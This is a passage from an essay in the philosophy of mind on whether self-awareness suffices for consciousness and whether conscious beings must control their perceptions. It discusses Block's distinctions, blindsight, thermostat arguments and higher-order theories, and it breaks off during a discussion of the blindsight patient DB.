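# Is self-awareness enough for consciousness, and must a conscious being be able to change its own perceptions?

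## What is meant by self-awareness and by consciousness here?

Consciousness here means experience, such as the ache of a bad tooth or the sound of rain on a roof. Philosophers usually describe it with a phrase that goes back to Thomas Nagel in 1974: a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in that state. Self-awareness is the ability to represent oneself as oneself, or one's states as one's own, as when someone thinks "I am tired" or recognizes their face in the mirror. In a waking adult the two nearly always occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

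Philosophers of mind disagree about how self-awareness and consciousness relate. Some hold that self-awareness is enough, so there is something it is like to be any system that is aware of itself. Others hold that a conscious being must also have some control over its own perceptions, so that it can change what it sees or feels by moving, acting on the world or shifting its attention. Weighing these views requires care because "consciousness" refers to several different things, and an argument about one is often mistaken for an argument about another.

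### Four notions under one word

Most writers start from Ned Block's distinctions. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and compared it with Aristotle's "velocity", which sometimes meant average speed and sometimes speed at an instant. He distinguished four notions of consciousness.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is experience itself, such as the pain of a stubbed toe or seeing, hearing, smelling or tasting something. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity, so he points to it with synonyms and examples. He also assumes that experience is distinct from any functional property, such as one that could be written as a computer program, and he acknowledges that this assumption is controversial. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, reject it, though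 Block thinks they can accept limited versions of many of his points.

A state has *access consciousness* when its content is available to use as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. For example, you can draw conclusions from the thought that grass is green, act on it or say it aloud. Block does not make speech a requirement, because he wants chimpanzees' states to be able to count. Since access depends on what a content can do within a system, a state can have it at one time and lack it at another, just as Block's car is accessible to him now but won't be later, when his wife has it. The feel of pain does not come and go in this way, because every pain has it.

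A creature has *monitoring consciousness* when it keeps track of its own states. If your leg hurts and you also think that it hurts, the thought is the monitoring. Some theorists picture monitoring as a kind of inner perception, others as internal scanning, and others as a thought that one is in a certain state. On the last view, the thought must not rest on observation or inference, so a man who works out from his own behaviour that he is angry does not thereby have conscious anger. The scanning version is easy to satisfy, since ordinary laptops scan themselves, as the philosopher Georges Rey pointed out in 1983, and nobody calls a laptop conscious for it. "Self-monitoring" is a good name for this minimal sense, in which a system detects and uses information about its own states, whether or not it has a concept of itself.

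*Self-consciousness*, finally, is having a concept of the self and being able to use it in thinking about oneself. In Block's example, experimenters paint coloured spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetized animals, which later wake and look in a mirror. Chimpanzees between 7 and 15 years old usually try to wipe the spot off. Monkeys do not, and human babies do nothing similar until the last half of their second year. Block concedes that the test may measure only whether an animal understands mirrors, but he asks what there is to understand about a mirror except that one is seeing oneself. Self-awareness is close to this fourth notion but somewhat looser, since a being might represent a state as its own without a fully developed concept of a self.

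Block accepts all four as kinds of consciousness, but he objects to identifying experience with monitoring or with self-consciousness, for two reasons. First, he says, even if dogs and monkeys have no self-consciousness, no one should deny that they feel pain. Second, although experiences often have a "me-ishness" about them, an experience of red and an experience of green have it equally and still feel different, so how they feel cannot consist in me-ishness.

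Neither reason settles whether self-awareness is enough for experience. If Block is right that dogs and monkeys have experience without self-awareness, then self-awareness is not *necessary* for experience, but every self-aware being might still have experiences. The argument from red and green shows that self-representation does not explain why one experience differs from another, though self-representation could still be what makes each of them an experience.

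### Knowing without seeing, hearing without noticing

Block needed cases in which access and experience come apart, and his best-known one is imaginary. It starts from blindsight, a real condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field and yet guess reliably about some of what is there. They guess only when an experimenter prompts them with a few options, such as an X or an O. Suppose, Block says, that one such patient learned to prompt himself. Unasked, he announces that there is a horizontal line in his blind field, and he adds that he does not actually see it. The information pops into his thoughts, much as some people just know which way north is. Block calls this superblindsight. The patient can reason from the presence of the line, act on it and mention it to others, so the content is access-conscious. If we take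 his word for the rest, there is nothing it is like for him to see the line. (His *thought* about the line may well be an experience. Block's point concerns the perceptual state that gives rise to the thought.)

No one seems to have found a patient like this, and Block claims only that the case is conceivable. How much it proves is also debatable. In the circulated draft of *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1994) graded access as poor, medium or really high in quality. Actual blindsight patients have poor access, the superblindsighter has medium access, and people with ordinary sight have the best. A functionalist can therefore agree that the superblindsighter has access without experience, and explain this by saying that his access is not quite good enough. To trouble the functionalist, Block needs a patient whose blindsight is functionally just as good as sight,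 and who still reports a difference. Block believes such a person is possible, but some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, find the description incoherent.

The drill example is meant to show the reverse, experience without access. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realize that a deafening pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. As Block describes it, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He distinguishes this from a slightly more intellectual version, in which you realize at noon that you *have been hearing* the noise. Only this second version involves monitoring, because your new belief is about yourself as well as the street.

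Block relies on introspection here, and says it is "not the last word, but it is the first word" about experience. The example has two weaknesses. First, he defines access as a content's being *poised* for use, so a noise you could have noticed at any moment seems to have been accessible before noon. Second, you may have only registered the noise before noon, without experiencing it. Block considers this second possibility in the draft for a similar case, a refrigerator compressor whose hum people notice only when it stops. He prefers the drill example because habituation may have removed the experience of the hum, leaving only an experience of the change.

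In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) argued that cases like the refrigerator do occur. According to Eisenkoeck's *Cognitive psychology* (2023), they played people a range of sounds, sometimes including pink noise (a steady hiss), and gradually turned the other sounds off until only the pink noise remained. Some participants denied hearing it but noticed a change when it suddenly stopped. The researchers took this as experience without knowledge of it. The result shows that the participants' hearing had registered the noise, but a listener who experienced only the stopping would behave the same way, which is Block's worry about the compressor.

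The other line, which *Methodological issues in consciousness research* reviews, goes back to the Sperling paradigm. People who briefly see a grid of letters usually say they saw all of them, yet can name only three to five. If a cue picks out one row after the grid has gone, they do just as well on that row, even though they couldn't have known which row it would be. So information about all the letters must have outlasted the display. Block concludes that people experience more than they can access, a claim known as overflow. His critics can reply that the surviving information was unconscious until the cue drew on it.

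### One kind of consciousness or two?

In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose treating phenomenal and access consciousness as two necessary conditions for a single thing rather than as two kinds of consciousness. They say a conscious experience needs content in a format that *could* feel like something, and a mechanism that gives the rest of the system access to that content. If either is missing, the processing is unconscious. Superblindsight is therefore unconscious, and so is the noise of the drill before noon, although that noise can become conscious in retrospect once a person gains access to it. This change of interpretation is notable because Mudrik also worked on the pink-noise experiment.

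Mudrik and colleagues want to resolve a dispute between sensory and cognitive theorists. Sensory theorists hold that the right processing in the brain's sensory areas is enough for experience, while cognitive theorists hold that frontal and parietal areas must take part. Mudrik and colleagues point to experiments in which participants see things without having to report them. Prefrontal activity shrinks a good deal when no report is required, which counts against the strongest form of the cognitive view, but most of these studies still find some prefrontal areas linked to conscious seeing. Both sides can be partly right if each has described one of two necessary conditions.

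In a reply in the same journal, *In defense of a distinction*, the philosopher Ian Phillips (2026) observes that anyone can restate Block's distinction in terms of two conditions: that there be something it is like to be in a state, and that the state's content be cognitively available. Block's thesis is then that a state can meet one condition without the other, and a new definition does not show that this is impossible. Mudrik and colleagues argue that content with no *possible* influence on behaviour must be unconscious. Phillips answers that Block's thesis does not require such content, since a state may affect what a person does without its content being cognitively available. He also thinks Mudrik and colleagues have replaced Block's distinction with one Uriah Kriegel had already drawn, between what makes an experience the particular experience it is and what makes it an experience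 at all. He rejects their proposal as a peace offer to the sensory theorists, calling it "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace".

Phillips has the better argument about the definition. If "conscious" comes to mean "accessed, among other things", people can still ask whether there is experience without access, but they will need a new word to ask it. The proposal may still be true as a hypothesis about brains, but it would then need its own evidence. The disagreement matters less for the question of self-awareness than one might expect, because the two sides differ over whether experience *requires* access, and neither holds that access is enough for it. Mudrik and colleagues give the example of an artificial system whose access to its own internal states does not make it conscious.

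### Conscious creatures and conscious states

People call both creatures and mental states conscious, but in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* sets out the usual divisions. A creature is conscious in one sense when it is awake rather than asleep or comatose. It is conscious *of* something when it perceives that thing, as a mouse that stays in its hole is conscious of the cat outside. A mental state, such as a pain or a glimpse of the cat, can be conscious in a further sense. Perceiving the cat does not by itself guarantee that the mouse's glimpse is an experience.

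Block argues that phenomenal consciousness belongs first to states, and to creatures only because they have those states. If someone in dreamless sleep suddenly has a pain, he is to that extent phenomenally conscious, because the pain is. Self-consciousness belongs first to creatures, since they are what think about themselves, and Block doubts whether "a self-conscious state" means anything clear. A theorist who says that self-awareness is enough for experience therefore has to get from a fact about a creature to a fact about its states. The most common way is to start, as higher-order theories of consciousness do, from the principle that a conscious state is one that its subject is in some way aware of being in. A more cautious theorist could claim only that a self-aware creature has some experiences, without saying which of its states they are.

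### The two claims and what would refute them

The first claim is that self-awareness suffices for experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be anything that is self-aware. One clear case of self-awareness without experience would refute this, but experience without self-awareness, in a dog or a newborn, would not. If the claim is only about creatures, the superblindsight patient doesn't refute it either, because he has plenty of other experiences. If being aware of oneself already means *experiencing* oneself, the claim is true by definition, so self-awareness here has to mean representing oneself and one's states as one's own, whether or not this involves experience.

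The second claim is that consciousness also requires control over perception, meaning that nothing has experiences unless it can change at least some of its own perceptual states. A being that had experiences without this control would be a counterexample. A thermostat changes the temperature it senses, but it is not a counterexample even if it has no experiences, because the claim does not say that control is enough for experience. Nor does the claim depend on whether self-awareness and control together are enough.

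If self-awareness guarantees experience, and experience requires control over one's perceptions, then every self-aware being must have that control. A self-aware being with no such control would be a counterexample to the second claim if it had experiences, and to the first if it had none.

Control comes in two forms. People control their perceptions *by acting* when they turn their heads, step closer to a painting or shut the window to block out the noise of a drill. They control them *from within* when they change what they perceive or picture without moving. Block's example is the feel of the shirt on your neck. When you attend to it, it moves from the background to the foreground, and your experience changes. Imagining a face changes your experience too. Someone who can no longer move may keep the second form, so a full counterexample to the claim that a conscious being must be able to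 change its own perceptions has to lack both. Block imagines an animal whose brain damage has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control but spared its experience. This animal does not clearly qualify, because it might still turn towards a noise.

Actual cases are harder to find than imagined ones, and harder to interpret. Refuting the first claim requires showing that experience is absent, and refuting the second requires showing that it is present, in beings that may be unable to tell us or whose reports are themselves in doubt. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, argues that improved measurement will not remove this difficulty, because sensory and cognitive theorists can each explain the same behaviour consistently and disagree only about which of it goes with experience. Imagined cases avoid the problem of measurement. A conceivable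 self-aware robot with no experience shows that the two *concepts* differ and puts the burden of proof on anyone who equates them, but it does not show whether any actual self-aware thing lacks experience.

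## Why does connecting a thermometer to a controller not seem to make it aware?

A thermometer responds to temperature, but hardly anyone thinks it feels warm or cold. Connecting it to a heater through a controller makes a thermostat, which acts to keep the room near a target temperature. By heating the room, the thermostat changes what its own sensor registers next, so it has a simple version of the control that some philosophers think a conscious being must have. It still doesn't seem to be aware of anything, though philosophers agree on this far more than on the reason for it.

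### The same sensor with and without a heater

Suppose an electronic thermometer is in a room at 20.0 °C on a winter evening, and the room cools by 0.05 °C a minute. (A real room would cool more slowly as it neared the outdoor temperature.) The reading depends on the room but doesn't affect anything in it.

Now wire the thermometer to a controller that turns a heater on when the reading falls below 19.5 °C and off when it rises above 20.5 °C. With the heater on, the room gains 0.10 °C a minute. Ignoring delays, the two arrangements go like this:

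| Minute | Thermometer alone | Thermometer with heater | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C | off |
| 10 | 19.5 °C | 19.5 °C | comes on |
| 15 | 19.25 °C | 20.0 °C | on |
| 20 | 19.0 °C | 20.5 °C | goes off |
| 30 | 18.5 °C | 20.0 °C | off |
| 40 | 18.0 °C | 19.5 °C | comes on |

Connecting the thermometer to a controller adds a target, here the band between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and a comparison between the reading and that target. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) gives the example of a digital wall thermostat. Its controller computes the difference between the current temperature and the set point, known as the error, and uses it to compute the voltage that switches the heater on or off. The connection also lets readings affect later ones. At minute 20 the connected sensor is 1.5 °C warmer than an unconnected one would have been, because of what it registered at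 minute 10.

The gap between the two thresholds also gives the device one bit of memory about its own past. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) treats the thermostat as a "minimal observer", a system with inputs, internal states and outputs whose outputs alter its later inputs. The paper's thermostat has two inputs, Cold and Hot. Cold always puts it in the ON state and Hot always puts it in the OFF state, whatever state it was in before. The device in the table needs a third input, for readings between the thresholds, which leaves its state unchanged. That is why the heater is off at minute 0, on at minute 15 and off again at minute 30, although the reading is 20.0 °C each time.

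If a system controls its perceptions whenever its output changes the later state of its sensor, then even a thermostat controls its perceptions. Perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as the control of perception, builds on loops of this kind. The thermostat example doesn't refute the claim that conscious beings must control their perceptions, but it shows that "perception" must mean more than a sensor state in that claim. A thermostat changes the state of its sensor, but whether it has any perceptual states to change is in dispute.

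The thermostat's control is also poor in other ways. Someone else picks its target, it usually cannot choose its sensor, and it cannot tell whether a reading is right. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, make this last point about a thermometer, which cannot detect an error in its own reading and adjust. Adding the heater does not help. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater will stay off while the room gets colder. An ordinary thermostat has nothing to check its reading against, although engineers can build ones that check themselves for faults.

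### A model of the room

In a certain sense, a thermostat contains a model of the room, which sounds more like having a mind. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof, now known as the good regulator theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, report that people sometimes use the theorem to argue for machine consciousness. On this argument, a machine that regulates its surroundings well must have an internal model of them, and having such a model is enough for some kind of experience.

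How much the theorem supports depends on what "model" means in it. Conant and Ashby suppose that a system can be in various states, *S*, that the regulator makes some response, *R*, and that the two together determine an outcome, *Z*. A good regulator keeps the outcome as uniform as possible, which means that it minimizes the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. If a regulator alternates between two responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes, the entropy can never be lower than under the better of the two policies that stick to one response. The simplest best regulator therefore has a single response to each state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. "Model" means only this mapping. For a thermostat with one threshold, *h* has two entries, which are to heat the room if it is cold and not to heat it if it is warm.

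*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) finds slightly more in the device. An on/off thermostat with a gap between its thresholds never settles at its target but swings around it indefinitely, as in the table. It therefore fails the stricter internal model principle from control theory. Under that principle, a controller can remove the error completely only if it contains a copy of whatever process it has to cancel. The thermostat still counts as a regulator in the wider sense, because its switching rule encodes a very compressed description of its environment: heating raises the temperature, rooms respond slowly, and the weather changes slowly.

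Bishop and Nasuto reply that the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulating something and does not address what suffices for consciousness. They are right, because the proof does not distinguish a two-line table from a detailed picture of a room. They also reply that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature, yet nobody concludes that it is conscious. This reply is weaker because it assumes that the thermostat is not conscious, which is the judgment that needs explaining.

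### Does a thermostat believe anything?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, provided one does so conservatively. When the philosopher John Searle asked him what his thermostat believed, he answered that it believed it was too hot, too cold or just right. Searle, whose account of the exchange is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), admires McCarthy's courage and calls this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer.

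McCarthy thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a machine only where they are the best way to express what someone knows about it. A child who has never heard of a bimetallic strip can understand that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is warm, and so correctly predict that the heating will stay off. Ascribing beliefs to a light switch or a telephone isn't useful in this way. McCarthy also limited the beliefs he ascribed to the thermostat. In a passage that the site Quotewise reproduces, he observed that the machines people had built so far rarely had beliefs *about* beliefs, which programs would need to reason about what they don't know.

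Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, had already replied that a science of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. In his view, thermostats are a counterexample to any theory that says they have beliefs. He asked what it would take for the piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be true or false and can be held firmly or tentatively, anxiously or confidently. The thermostat has nothing that corresponds to holding a belief tentatively. Searle's claim that everyone knows thermostats lack beliefs is harder to assess, because McCarthy denied it.

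In his essay "True Believers" and later in *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Treating a thermostat this way adds almost nothing, because the rule "below 19.5 °C, on; above 20.5 °C, off" already predicts everything it does. Dennett also noted that the same controller, attached to a float and a valve, would regulate the water in a tank, so its internal states are no more about warmth than about water levels. If the device had more ways of detecting that a room is cold and more ways of responding, fewer other interpretations would fit it. Dennett thought that there is no exact point in this process at which real belief begins.

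His account explains, without relying on intuition alone, why people are reluctant to credit a thermostat with beliefs and why they are tempted to. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) recounts Dennett's view that evolution has disposed people to treat anything that acts purposefully as having beliefs, since this helps them predict what it will do. But the whole dispute is about belief, not experience. McCarthy could be right that the thermostat has three beliefs even if it experiences nothing, just as the superblindsight patient believes that there is a line in his blind field without seeing it. If Searle is right that it has no beliefs, it could in principle still feel something, as a newborn baby presumably does before it believes much.

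### Whose reading is it?

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Fred Dretske argued that an experience is a kind of representation, and that a state represents something if it has the *function* of carrying information about it. A thermometer's reading has this function only because people gave it one. If everyone used the column of mercury as a paperweight, it would still rise and fall with the temperature, but it would no longer have the function of indicating temperature, so it could not misrepresent it. Dretske held that the senses got their functions from evolution, so what they represent doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

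Dretske added that a state with a natural function must also supply information to a system that can form beliefs and learn from what it receives. The reflex that controls blood pressure shows why he needed this condition. Stretch receptors in the neck arteries and the aorta monitor blood pressure, and when it drops, the reflex speeds up the heart within a beat or two and the pressure rises again. This control loop has an evolved sensor and runs in a living, conscious body, yet people don't feel the steady stream of readings it uses, although they may feel faint if their blood pressure falls too far.

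The blood-pressure loop is better evidence than the thermostat because a person can tell us what they experience. It suggests that sensing a quantity and correcting it is not enough to make the sensed value part of anyone's experience. An opponent could reply that the reflex has a tiny experience of its own, which the person can't report, and nobody can rule that out. But the opponent would still have to explain why the person's experience includes some of the body's loops and not others. Dretske's answer is that only some of them supply information to the system that forms beliefs.

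If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact duplicate of you, its eyes would have no evolved functions. Dretske's appeal to history therefore implies that the duplicate would have no experiences, at least at first. He accepted this, but many philosophers find it harder to believe than that a thermostat feels cold. They can drop the requirement about origins and keep the one about beliefs, which still excludes the thermostat unless McCarthy was right that thermostats have beliefs.

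The psychologist Axel Cleeremans separates *sensitivity* from *awareness*. In "The Radical Plasticity Thesis" (2011), he describes a thermostat as sensitive to temperature in the way that a Venus flytrap is sensitive to movement on its leaves: each responds in a specific way to a specific condition. Awareness, he says, also requires that a system know that it knows, and that it care about the states it is in. The thermostat meets neither condition, since it only compares the room's temperature with a setting, and nothing in it represents that comparison. Cleeremans acknowledges that he relies on intuition when he says that thermostats and flytraps have no experiences at all, and that others may not share it. The distinction is useful because much learned human skill also involves sensitivity without awareness. But anyone who says that awareness requires knowing that one knows is siding with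 higher-order theories, which Dretske, for one, rejected.

### The case for the thermostat

David Chalmers thinks thermostats have been dismissed too quickly. The philosopher Dan Lloyd had proposed a small artificial neural network, NETtalk, as a model of consciousness. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why not use a thermostat instead. Like the network, a thermostat takes an input, transforms it quickly and produces an output. It can be interpreted as representing the temperature around it, and it captures a distinction that matters to people too, between hot and cold. Chalmers imagines a traumatized creature that can now distinguish only hot from cold but still experiences both. A thermostat looks like a reasonable model of that creature's mind.

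Chalmers then looks for a kind of processing that conscious beings have and thermostats lack. If experience required the ability to report it, cats and dogs would have none. If it required the ability to think about one's own experience, dogs might again have none, and perhaps people would not experience the edges of their visual field, which they seem to do without thinking about it. Complexity alone cannot be the answer, because it matters only for what it makes possible. Life needs complexity because adaptation and reproduction do, and anyone who says consciousness needs it too must still say what for. Chalmers thinks that once you remove everything a simple animal could do without, what remains is the ability to make discriminations and make the results available for controlling behaviour, which a very simple system could have.

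Chalmers concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. His larger conclusion is that even if a thermostat or a simple network did have experiences, its wiring would not explain why it had them, and neither would a more complicated wiring diagram. He thinks the simplicity of the example makes this easier to see.

One can resist the argument by pointing to Chalmers's own requirement that the results of a discrimination be available to the *overall* system. In a person, the warmth of a room is available for many purposes, such as taking off a jumper, remembering the room as stuffy, or asking someone to open a window. In a thermostat it is available for only one, and there is hardly any overall system beyond the switch. Someone who ties experience to wide availability can therefore deny that thermostats have experience without denying that dogs do.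 Chalmers would presumably ask how many uses are enough, and any exact number would be arbitrary. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because some people are definitely bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Chalmers does show, however, that someone who draws the line at wide availability needs a reason to think that this difference between dogs and thermostats, rather than some other, is the one that accounts for experience.

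In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette discusses a version of the argument from Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind*. The argument moves from a human brain through a mouse's to ever simpler systems, and the question is where experience could suddenly stop. Brette doesn't dismiss the idea that a thermostat is conscious merely because it is counterintuitive, but he has two objections. The first uses the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everyone else freezes until she twitches it again. Brette says that nobody experiences anything while frozen, so experience requires change over time, and a thing that stays in the state "cold" cannot have any. This may show that there is no experience in a steady state, but it doesn't rule out experience in the thermostat in the table, which changes state every 10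 or 20 minutes and whose sensor changes all the time.

Brette's other, deeper objection is that temperature exists only for the people who look at a thermostat, not for the thermostat itself. You could swap its temperature sensor for another kind of sensor, or for a random number generator, and the controller would work exactly as before. Only an outside observer can link the controller's states with temperature, so the controller can't be conscious *of* temperature. This resembles Dennett's point about the water tank. A commenter under the post replied that the same is true of the brain, because running a current into the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light that isn't there. The comparison is fair, and it shows that Brette's argument concerns what an experience would be about. The argument doesn't rule out that a thermostat has some experience that is not of anything in the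 room.

Brette then asks what such a device could learn about its world from the inside. An ordinary thermostat responds automatically to its signal, so it would have only that signal, flipping back and forth, to learn from. If the device could choose whether to heat and remember what it had done, it could discover that heating eventually flips the signal, and that the longer it heats, the later the signal flips back. These regularities would amount to a concept of temperature from its own point of view. Brette doesn't think this would make the device conscious, but his example shows that changing one's sensor state, which any thermostat does, differs from being able to discover *that* one changes it.

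### What integrated information theory implies

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) attributes some experience to simple devices, depending on how their parts are connected. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together constrain the system's own past and future states more than they would separately. This extent is called Φ (phi). To calculate it, one finds the way of cutting the connections between the system's parts that makes the least difference. Φ is the size of that difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience.

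In a thermometer the causes run one way, from the air to the sensor to the display. The display doesn't affect the sensor, so cutting the connections in that direction makes no difference and Φ is zero. In 2008, under an earlier version of the theory, Tononi accepted that even a photodiode, which only distinguishes light from dark, has one bit of consciousness. In the version that Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi published in 2014, a one-way system has none, but a photodiode made of two elements that act on each other has a little.

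Connecting the thermometer to a heater creates a causal loop from sensor to controller to heater to air and back to the sensor, which could matter for consciousness under IIT. But most of the loop lies outside the box on the wall. Under Brette's post, another commenter pointed out that his thermostat would have no consciousness under the 2014 version of IIT because it is purely one-way. Brette answered that it is not exactly one-way if you count its coupling with its surroundings. Both have a point, because the box alone is close to one-way, apart from the bit of memory that keeps the heater on at 20.0 °C, while the box, heater and air together form a loop. But then the candidate for consciousness is a heated room, which would be conscious under IIT only if it had more Φ than any system that overlaps with it. Elshatlawy and colleagues say in a footnote that such a feedback system could have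 an extremely rudimentary consciousness under IIT. Whether it does depends on how one divides the system into parts.

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected on his blog that the theory attributes more than tiny amounts of consciousness to simple systems. He showed that Φ can be enormous in systems that do nothing remotely intelligent, such as a large, regular network of simple logic gates that applies one fixed mathematical operation to its input. A big enough network would have more Φ than a human brain. Aaronson took this as a refutation. He argued that a theory of which things are conscious has to get the clear cases right, because otherwise we would not know what it was a theory of.

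Tononi accepted that a big enough grid of logic gates would be conscious, and replied that intuition is no guide to such things. He asked Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. The experience seems almost empty, yet it contains a vast space in which every point lies next to others, and the parts of the brain that support it are arranged rather like a grid. His method was to test the theory where people can report their experiences, for instance by comparing waking with dreamless sleep, and then apply it to cases where they can't.

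This is a respectable method in science, but it works only if the tests on humans favour the theory over its rivals, and several theories predict that a waking brain will be more richly connected than a sleeping one. Aaronson's principle has its own weakness. The conviction that a grid or a thermostat feels nothing is strong and widely shared, but no one reached it by checking, and we would presumably hold it even if it were false. With a dog, we can at least go by its nervous system and behaviour, which are like ours. A thermostat's failure to report feelings is very little evidence that it has none, because it would have no way to tell us.

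### How recent criteria exclude it

Several preprints from 2026 use the thermostat to test a criterion for consciousness or something close to it. A criterion independently supports the common view that a thermostat is not aware only if there is some reason to accept the criterion apart from that view. It also helps if applying the criterion to other cases has consequences that its defenders did not choose.

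Some accounts start from the judgment that a thermostat is not conscious. *The New Tractatus Program* (2026) lists what a conscious perspective requires, including integration, stability over time and a role in control. It notes that immune systems, markets and thermostats with memory may have several of these features without being conscious, so it does not claim that the list is sufficient. Chandaria and colleagues score systems on 37 indicators drawn from theories of consciousness and combine the scores into a probability. The probability is 1.000 for a healthy adult human and 0.000 for a thermostat, which they report as a check that the model behaves sensibly. An easy case is a fair way to check a model, but a result used for that check cannot also be evidence about whether the thermostat is conscious.

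The scoring depends on judgment too. Chandaria and colleagues charitably credit the thermostat with two indicators, homeostatic regulation of some kind and responses that scale with events. The second is too generous for an on/off device, since its heater is either fully on or fully off. They don't credit it with sensorimotor coupling, although its output changes its input, or with recursivity, which Brette and his commenter disagreed about. A different scorer would probably still give it a low score. But the claim that the thermostat is unconscious whichever theories one favours holds only if one accepts those scores, and some defenders of IIT might not.

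Other preprints give a reason. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching. The paper denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it compares the temperature with a number without weighing how much the difference matters. This criterion is about agency, so it doesn't need to cover experience. Wu and Xiao ask when a system monitors itself. They first propose that it must detect and correct its own errors, but they note that a thermostat is also a closed loop and yet "uncontroversially not a self-monitor", so they add that the target must come from within the system. A person sets the thermostat's target, whereas the artificial agents in their experiments learn their own. Wu and Xiao plainly adjusted the criterion to exclude the thermostat. They don't offer it as a test of experience, and it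 would be a poor one, because a person who shivers feels cold even though nobody chooses or learns to have a body temperature of about 37 °C.

Bishop and Nasuto also tie consciousness to metabolism, the process by which a living thing keeps rebuilding its own parts. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will fall apart if it does not eat, whereas nothing happens to a thermostat when the room is cold. This argument does not depend on first judging whether thermostats are aware. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism without a nervous system, contracts less and less when something repeatedly jolts it, and Bishop and Nasuto treat this as real learning. On their view, such a cell seems a better candidate for experience than any computer program, which many people would find surprising. But they don't establish why having something at stake should *feel* like anything. Nobody feels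 the blood-pressure reflex working, for example, even though it keeps a metabolizing body alive.

Khadangi (2026) proposes the riskiest criterion in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*. He conjectures that a minimal subject of experience exists wherever a continuing physical process makes discriminations whose consequences shape its own later discriminations, and no other process can inherit those consequences in its place. He grants that a thermostat changes the temperature it will later detect. But he excludes it because its switching need not remake the organization that produces its later switching, and because an equivalent unit could replace it without interrupting any accumulated history. He accepts that bacteria and simple learning controllers might qualify, and he refuses to add a complexity threshold just to exclude them.

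The thermostat in the table is a problem for Khadangi. If a technician replaces it at minute 15, when the room is at 20.0 °C and the heater is on, with a new unit of the same model that starts in the OFF state, the heater goes off, the room begins to cool, and the next 25 minutes or so go differently. The old unit had a history that affected what it did next, though that history was only one bit long. The technician could copy that bit into the new unit, but Khadangi insists that copying a state does not transfer the history behind it. He can't object that the bit lasts only a few minutes, because he allows short-lived changes to count. He could reply that one bit is too little, but that would add a complexity threshold, which he has declined to do.

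## Does being aware of a mental state make that state conscious?

The most developed case that self-awareness is enough for experience comes from higher-order theories of consciousness. A first-order state, such as seeing a red light, represents the world or the body. A higher-order state, such as the thought "I am seeing red", represents another of one's own mental states. Higher-order theorists claim that a first-order state becomes an experience when its subject has the right kind of higher-order state about it. On this view, a thermostat feels nothing because nothing in it represents its own sensing, and much of what happens in a human brain is unfelt for the same reason.

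Higher-order theories start from the transitivity principle, which says that a conscious state is one its subject is in some way aware of being in. Few people would call a pain conscious if the person who had it was unaware of it. The principle can be read as saying only that awareness of a state is necessary for that state to be conscious, but higher-order theorists also need this awareness to be enough to make the state conscious.

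Being aware of a mental state is not always enough to make it conscious, since a man can work out that he is angry without his anger being conscious. Higher-order theorists therefore exclude awareness that comes from conscious inference. They support this restricted view with cases in which people seem to perceive things without being aware of perceiving them.

### Stopping at a red light without noticing

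In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong described a driver who has been deep in thought or conversation and suddenly "comes to", with no idea what the last few miles were like. The driver must have seen the road, or the car would have crashed. If there was a red light on the way, the driver saw it and braked. In Armstrong's view, the driver perceived the light without being aware of perceiving it, so the perception was unconscious.

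The driver may instead have experienced the red light and forgotten it at once. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes a similar suggestion from theorists who think first-order states are enough for experience. They suggest that people who watch a video closely and miss a person in a gorilla suit may have seen the gorilla but failed to remember it, because it had nothing to do with their task. Armstrong's case depends on what the driver remembers on coming to, so it can't rule out that the driver saw the light and forgot it.

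Blindsight avoids the problem, because patients can say whether they are aware of something immediately after it appears. In 1973 surgeons removed a malformation from the brain of a man known as DB, along with much of his right primary visual cortex, which left him blind in the left half of his visual field. About thirty years later, Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz tested him with a small, faint patch of stripes (*Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, 2007). The patch appeared for two seconds in one of two time intervals. DB pressed a button to say which interval, then another to say whether he had been aware of the patch. The researchers told him to answer "unaware" only if he had no awareness of any kind.

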